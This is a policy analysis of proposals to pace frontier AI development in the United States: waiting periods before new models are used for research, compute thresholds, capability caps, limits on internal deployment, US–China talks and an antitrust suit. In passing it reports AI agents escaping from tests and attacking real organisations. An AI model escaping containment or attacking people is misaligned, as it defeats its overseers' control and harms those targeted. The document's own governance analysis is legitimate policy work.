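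The proposed wait would delay research by less than its full length, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.8 times as fast. During a 75-day wait, a company using the old model does work that would take 112.5 days without AI. The new model would have let it do the same work in 62.5 days, so the wait sets it back 12.5 days. If the old and new models instead made research two and six times as fast, the same wait would set the company back 50 days. The rule would therefore slow research only slightly when progress is steady, but much more if one model suddenly transformed research.

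That is a good feature, but the rule would be hard to enforce. A new model might write training data or suggest an experiment without leaving an obvious trace in its successor. Companies would also have to agree on when a model counts as new, since developers use unfinished versions during training. Evaluators inside the companies would help with both problems.

### When to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic share data on how quickly their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure the improvement and when it should make them slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). Anthropic's main proposal, Amodei's waiting period, would apply to every new model regardless of how fast AI was progressing, while OpenAI's main proposal would set thresholds based on how capable AI had become compared with people.

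A threshold based on human ability lets companies keep going at full speed while AI is still weak. But AI surpasses people at different skills at different times, so a threshold for overall intelligence could miss a model like Mythos, which was well ahead of the industry's trend only in computer security. Setting a separate threshold for each dangerous skill would require many more tests.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

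Nobody can yet measure growth in AI capabilities well enough to enforce a cap on it. Suppose the law allowed a company to improve its models at no more than 1.5 times its earlier pace. METR's main figure for Anthropic, 1.9, would exceed the limit, but METR's other reasonable results went as low as 1.1, so Anthropic could cite a credible calculation that put it within the limit. Companies also learn how capable a model is only after training it, so regulators could block the model's use but would be too late to prevent the growth.

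Inputs are easier to check beforehand. A regulator could limit the computing power a company uses for experiments, or the number of AI agents doing research. But a company that found a better method would make more progress with the same inputs, so it could pull ahead without exceeding the limit.

### Why computing thresholds can miss a new method

Many AI laws already use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether they cover it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26, as does California's SB 53. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this measure appeals to governments. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy,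 so officials can see who is preparing one. More computing power also used to improve models fairly predictably, which let officials guess roughly what was coming and leave small companies alone.

Those advantages disappear if a developer finds a method that needs much less computing power. Suppose a model with dangerous abilities takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the American threshold. A method ten times as efficient would produce the same model with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The developer would then escape the regulator's notice just as it moved well ahead of its rivals.

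DeepSeek's R1 is close to a real case. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training the base model took more than 80% of the computing used for R1, so training R1 took at most about 4 × 10^24 operations in total. That is less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one. Yet R1 reproduced the most important new method of 2024, and an improved version of R1 matched the first model to use that method.

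Gradual improvements also make a fixed threshold less effective. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need a tenth as many in two and a half years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover many ordinary models as well.

Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs. Scale has since mattered more than those results suggested, probably including for Mythos, so a threshold based on scale will still cover most frontier models. It is most likely to miss a model built on a breakthrough in method, which is also the kind of advance that could surprise everyone else.

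The European law partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first. Capability tests, like the NSA's classified test of hacking skill, measure the danger more directly but can't be run until there is a model to test. It makes sense to use computing power as an early warning and capability tests to decide what a developer may do. Caputo would also have regulators watch data, the computing power models use to answer, and new algorithms. Companies guard their algorithms more closely than almost anything else, so a law would probably have to require them to report major changes confidentially.

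### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks and adopt safeguards before releasing a large model, and to undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence and warned that a law aimed only at the largest models might give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

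Newsom had a point about the need for evidence. SB 1047 defined the models it covered largely by computing power and cost, just before reasoning models showed how much a cheap change in training could do. Early rules may also address the wrong danger. President Trump's June order covers only models that are good at hacking, but the next emergencies involved agents escaping from tests and the mathematics of encryption. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. These frameworks are popular partly because they commit governments to little before more evidence is available.

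The main argument for acting early is that laws take time to come into force. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in early 2027, most of it would not apply until the second half of 2028. At the recent pace, frontier models gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's index in 18 months, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If a government waits for clear proof that AI is speeding up its own development, it might need the law almost immediately and would then have to improvise, as officials did in June.

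The evidence has also grown considerably since 2024, and now includes the hacking skill of Mythos, AI agents' attacks on real organisations and METR's findings at Anthropic. It is enough to justify powers that impose little burden until someone uses them, such as access for testers, incident reports and authority to stop a model in an emergency, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is near. The argument for waiting is stronger for a permanent cap on growth, which needs better measurements than anyone has.

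Officials can misuse emergency powers. The Fable 5 order rested on evidence that the government never published. A law could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring officials to give written reasons, setting an expiry date for each order, and letting a company appeal quickly.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress can move fast after a technological shock. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the United States bombed Hiroshima. An AI law enacted equally fast after the announcement of Mythos would be signed on 2 April 2027.

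The army backed the first proposal, which appeared in October 1945. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed it, fearing military control of their research. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill that put a civilian commission in charge. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress became much more interested in secrecy. The final act kept the civilian commission but gave the government ownership of nearly all material usable in bombs. It also created a category of "restricted data" that was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a scientist with no connection to the government. Sharing such data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

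The secrecy rules cut off Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill in 1943 that their countries would work together on atomic weapons, but the agreement was secret, and McMahon later said he had not known about it. Britain decided in 1947 to make its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Britain and the United States did not resume close cooperation on nuclear weapons until 1958. The act did not preserve the American monopoly, since Soviet spies had already taken much of what they needed.

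Acting quickly was easier in 1946 because the government already owned the factories and employed the scientists. Today private companies own the models and sell them to millions of customers. A law like the one passed in 1946 would mean taking over working businesses, and Congress has shown little interest in doing that.

The mistakes would be easier to repeat. Legislators again have to write rules without seeing the most important facts, because companies keep their strongest models and best methods secret and the administration has not published its testing framework. The United States could also shut out its allies again. The June export letter applied even to British users, although Britain's AI Security Institute had done some of the best public testing of Anthropic's models. If Congress made the details of advanced AI secret by law, it would need to write in an explicit exception for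 such partners before the law took effect.

### What the United States and China have said

A national law cannot slow a foreign developer, so some advocates of pacing want an agreement with China. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

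Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

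Even if Bessent is right, the agreement would build on a narrower one from 2024, in which President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits how capable a model may be, how fast a company may improve it, or how much research AI may do, so a country could keep both and still race towards superintelligence.

A limit on capability would be much harder to negotiate than the incident channel. Chinese models are roughly half a year behind American ones, so China might see a shared cap on the rate of improvement as a way to keep it behind. An absolute ceiling would let China catch up, which many American officials would dislike. Either limit would require inspections, and progress is hard to measure even when a company cooperates. The incident channel is more modest, but both countries can use it without agreeing on who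 is ahead.

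## How regulation would change the race

A rule that slows AI development can also change who is ahead. The effect depends mostly on which companies the rule covers and whether it limits their sales or their research. The export letter of June 2026 covered only Anthropic, so it is a test of how much rivals gain when a government restrains one company.

### An order against one company

Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 for 18 days, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. Customers complained at once. More than a hundred technology and security executives, some of them from Google, signed a letter saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

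There is little sign that many customers left. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, which included the whole suspension. Its share of Ramp's business customers rose by ten percentage points between April and October, though comparing those two months would miss a brief dip in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. A ban of several months would probably have done much more damage.

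OpenAI also had little time to benefit, because officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 before the ban on Fable 5 had ended.

The letter affected Anthropic's research as well as its sales. For two weeks, the company's foreign employees could not use either model. If that had continued, rivals could have gained in research too.

Such orders may reward political skill. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that companies would compete for favours from regulators instead of building better tools. A legal expert quoted in the same article asked why a developer would volunteer for government tests if it thought officials would act harshly on inaccurate results.

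### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

A rule that covers every developer costs small ones a larger share of their revenue. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.03% of its revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 40%. Such a rule would hardly change the ranking of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it would make it harder for anyone to join them.

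This is why David Sacks calls Dario Amodei's plan for federal legislation regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He adds that they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He says today's leading models are trained with about 10^27, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His worry about start-ups is reasonable if the threshold stays fixed, because a company that trains models with 10^24 operations today and quadruples its computing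 power every year would cross it in about 20 months.

Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to cover some small developers, but it doesn't lower their compliance costs.

The evidence about the companies' motives is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The New York legislator Alex Bores says in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits. That would be odd if OpenAI expected audits mainly to hurt its smaller rivals. Even if Sacks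 is wrong about the companies' motives, he could still be right about the effect.

Raising the threshold to 10^27 would spare start-ups, but it could also exempt a company that had found a much more efficient method. A better compromise would be to require smaller developers to run a cheap capability test, and require full audits only if their models do well on it. The government could pay for the test.

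A different problem with voluntary rules is that companies that ignore them gain on those that follow them. Amodei has compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The writer David Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

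A rule that applies only to releases would let a leading developer keep its best model for its own research. This became more pressing in November, when Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei later confirmed part of the report, including that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

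Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but it can extend the developer's lead, because staff can still use the model to build the next one. Suppose a rule bans the release of any model that scores above 170 on some index, and the leader gains 15 points a year. Eight months after the leader reaches 170, its internal model will be 10 points above the best model anyone can legally release, and outsiders may think that progress has stopped.

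The leader would lose sales in exchange for this advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue from new models to buy chips, whereas Google could pay for them with advertising revenue for years. A long ban on releases might therefore help Google most, even if its model was not the best when the ban began.

A law could also close this gap by restricting internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, staff could use the version only for safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if the new model was needed to stop a harmful one.

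Inspectors would also need to know what a company's chips were doing, because staff could run a restricted model on unmonitored computers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to report how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and capabilities research, and outside auditors to check the reports. He argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every limit on research depends on these audited reports.

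### Why a six-week delay changes so little

Anthropic has already postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

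Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model implies that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably a slight underestimate.

The two judgements differ because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its other research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods, improve existing models, and use the chips reserved for the run for other work. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply whatever they have discovered since November. The new model may arrive six weeks late, but it should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

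What Anthropic does lose is six weeks of the new model's help with research. Suppose its current models make research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 1.6 times as fast. The delay then costs

42 days × (1 − 1.5/1.6) ≈ 2.6 days

These speeds are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but the example shows how a six-week delay can shrink to a few days.

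The six-week pause in pretraining may have delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Audited reports on computing power could settle the question.

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research should have a larger effect, because the wait recurs with each model and every delay also postpones later models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total delay using the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't independent of Lifland's.

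| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
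| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

All of these numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland's estimate for the longest wait is generous because it assumes the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the numbers fall well short of what Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down could greatly reduce the risks if it bought "even an extra year or two" (Amodei, 2026).

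A cap on computing power for research might achieve that. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example initially uses 64% of its computing power for such research, so the cap would cut this by more than three quarters. Greenblatt's exponents imply that a cut of that size would roughly halve the speed of research on algorithms if research labour stayed the same.

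### Who gains when everyone slows down

A cap on the percentage of computing power used for research would favour the companies with the most chips, because a company with twice as many as its rival would still have twice as much computing power for research. The cap would also make an existing lead last longer. A 3.75-point lead would last three months if the rival gained 15 points a year, but six months if both developers slowed to half that pace. This would give governments more time to respond to the leader's model, but it would also give the leader longer to profit from it.

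The effect of a waiting period depends on whether followers have to wait too. Anthropic's experiment applies only to models that advance the frontier. Suppose a law with the same test required a 60-day wait, and the leader was 90 days ahead. If the leader finished its new model on day 0, it could start using it for research on day 60. The follower would finish an equally good model on day 90 and could use it immediately, since it would no longer advance the frontier. The leader's head start would shrink from 90 days to 30. If every company had to wait 60 days, the follower would start on day 150 and the head start would still be 90 days.

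Other limits could favour companies with particular strengths. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models of 2024, so a company that was especially good at reinforcement learning could move ahead without reaching the limit, unless the other measurements in Pachocki's plan showed its progress.

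### Would limits hand the lead to China?

Many officials oppose slowing down because American rules don't bind Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The Speaker of the House gave a similar warning that month, according to AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026).

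Whether regulation would let China overtake the United States depends on the length of the delay. Chinese models are roughly half a year behind American ones. If China kept its present pace, a 14-day wait that set American companies back 37 days would leave them with most of that lead, while a 60-day wait would shrink it by about four months. A year's delay would put China ahead.

However, China would probably slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal. The effect would fade as Chinese companies came closer to the frontier, because they would have less to copy.

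The United States could also rely on its computing power. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country has nine times as much as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this advantage could make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could then match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

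His argument is weaker if China pools its companies' chips while American companies keep competing with one another, because a single American company has a much smaller advantage than the country as a whole. The argument also assumes that China can't get many more chips from abroad.

Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres that supplied computing power. To address this, the United States has since 19 November required companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

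Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year apart if it loses this access completely. That would add about three months to its typical lag, which is most of the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. The chip rule could therefore give American companies room to slow down without losing their lead. But Moonshot's estimate assumes the worst case, and the rule is too new to have shown its full effect. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants Congress to go further and supports three bills on chip controls.

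Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether the United States can make AI safe by slowing down mostly on its own. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to control superintelligence, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to slow down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If talks failed, he would restart research but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

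### The antitrust lawsuit

American companies can't agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development.

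Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a secret deal would be, but the suit could still discourage companies from discussing specific limits. Amodei had already written that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

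The subscribers' concern has some basis. If the leading companies agreed to delay their models together, none would lose customers to the others, and all could sell their existing models for longer. Companies outside the agreement, such as Meta or the Chinese developers, would have a chance to catch up.

A company can lawfully slow down by itself, as Anthropic has done, but it risks falling behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by company employees, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down. A law that set the same limits for all American developers would remove much of that pressure, and companies could obey it without an agreement with their rivals.
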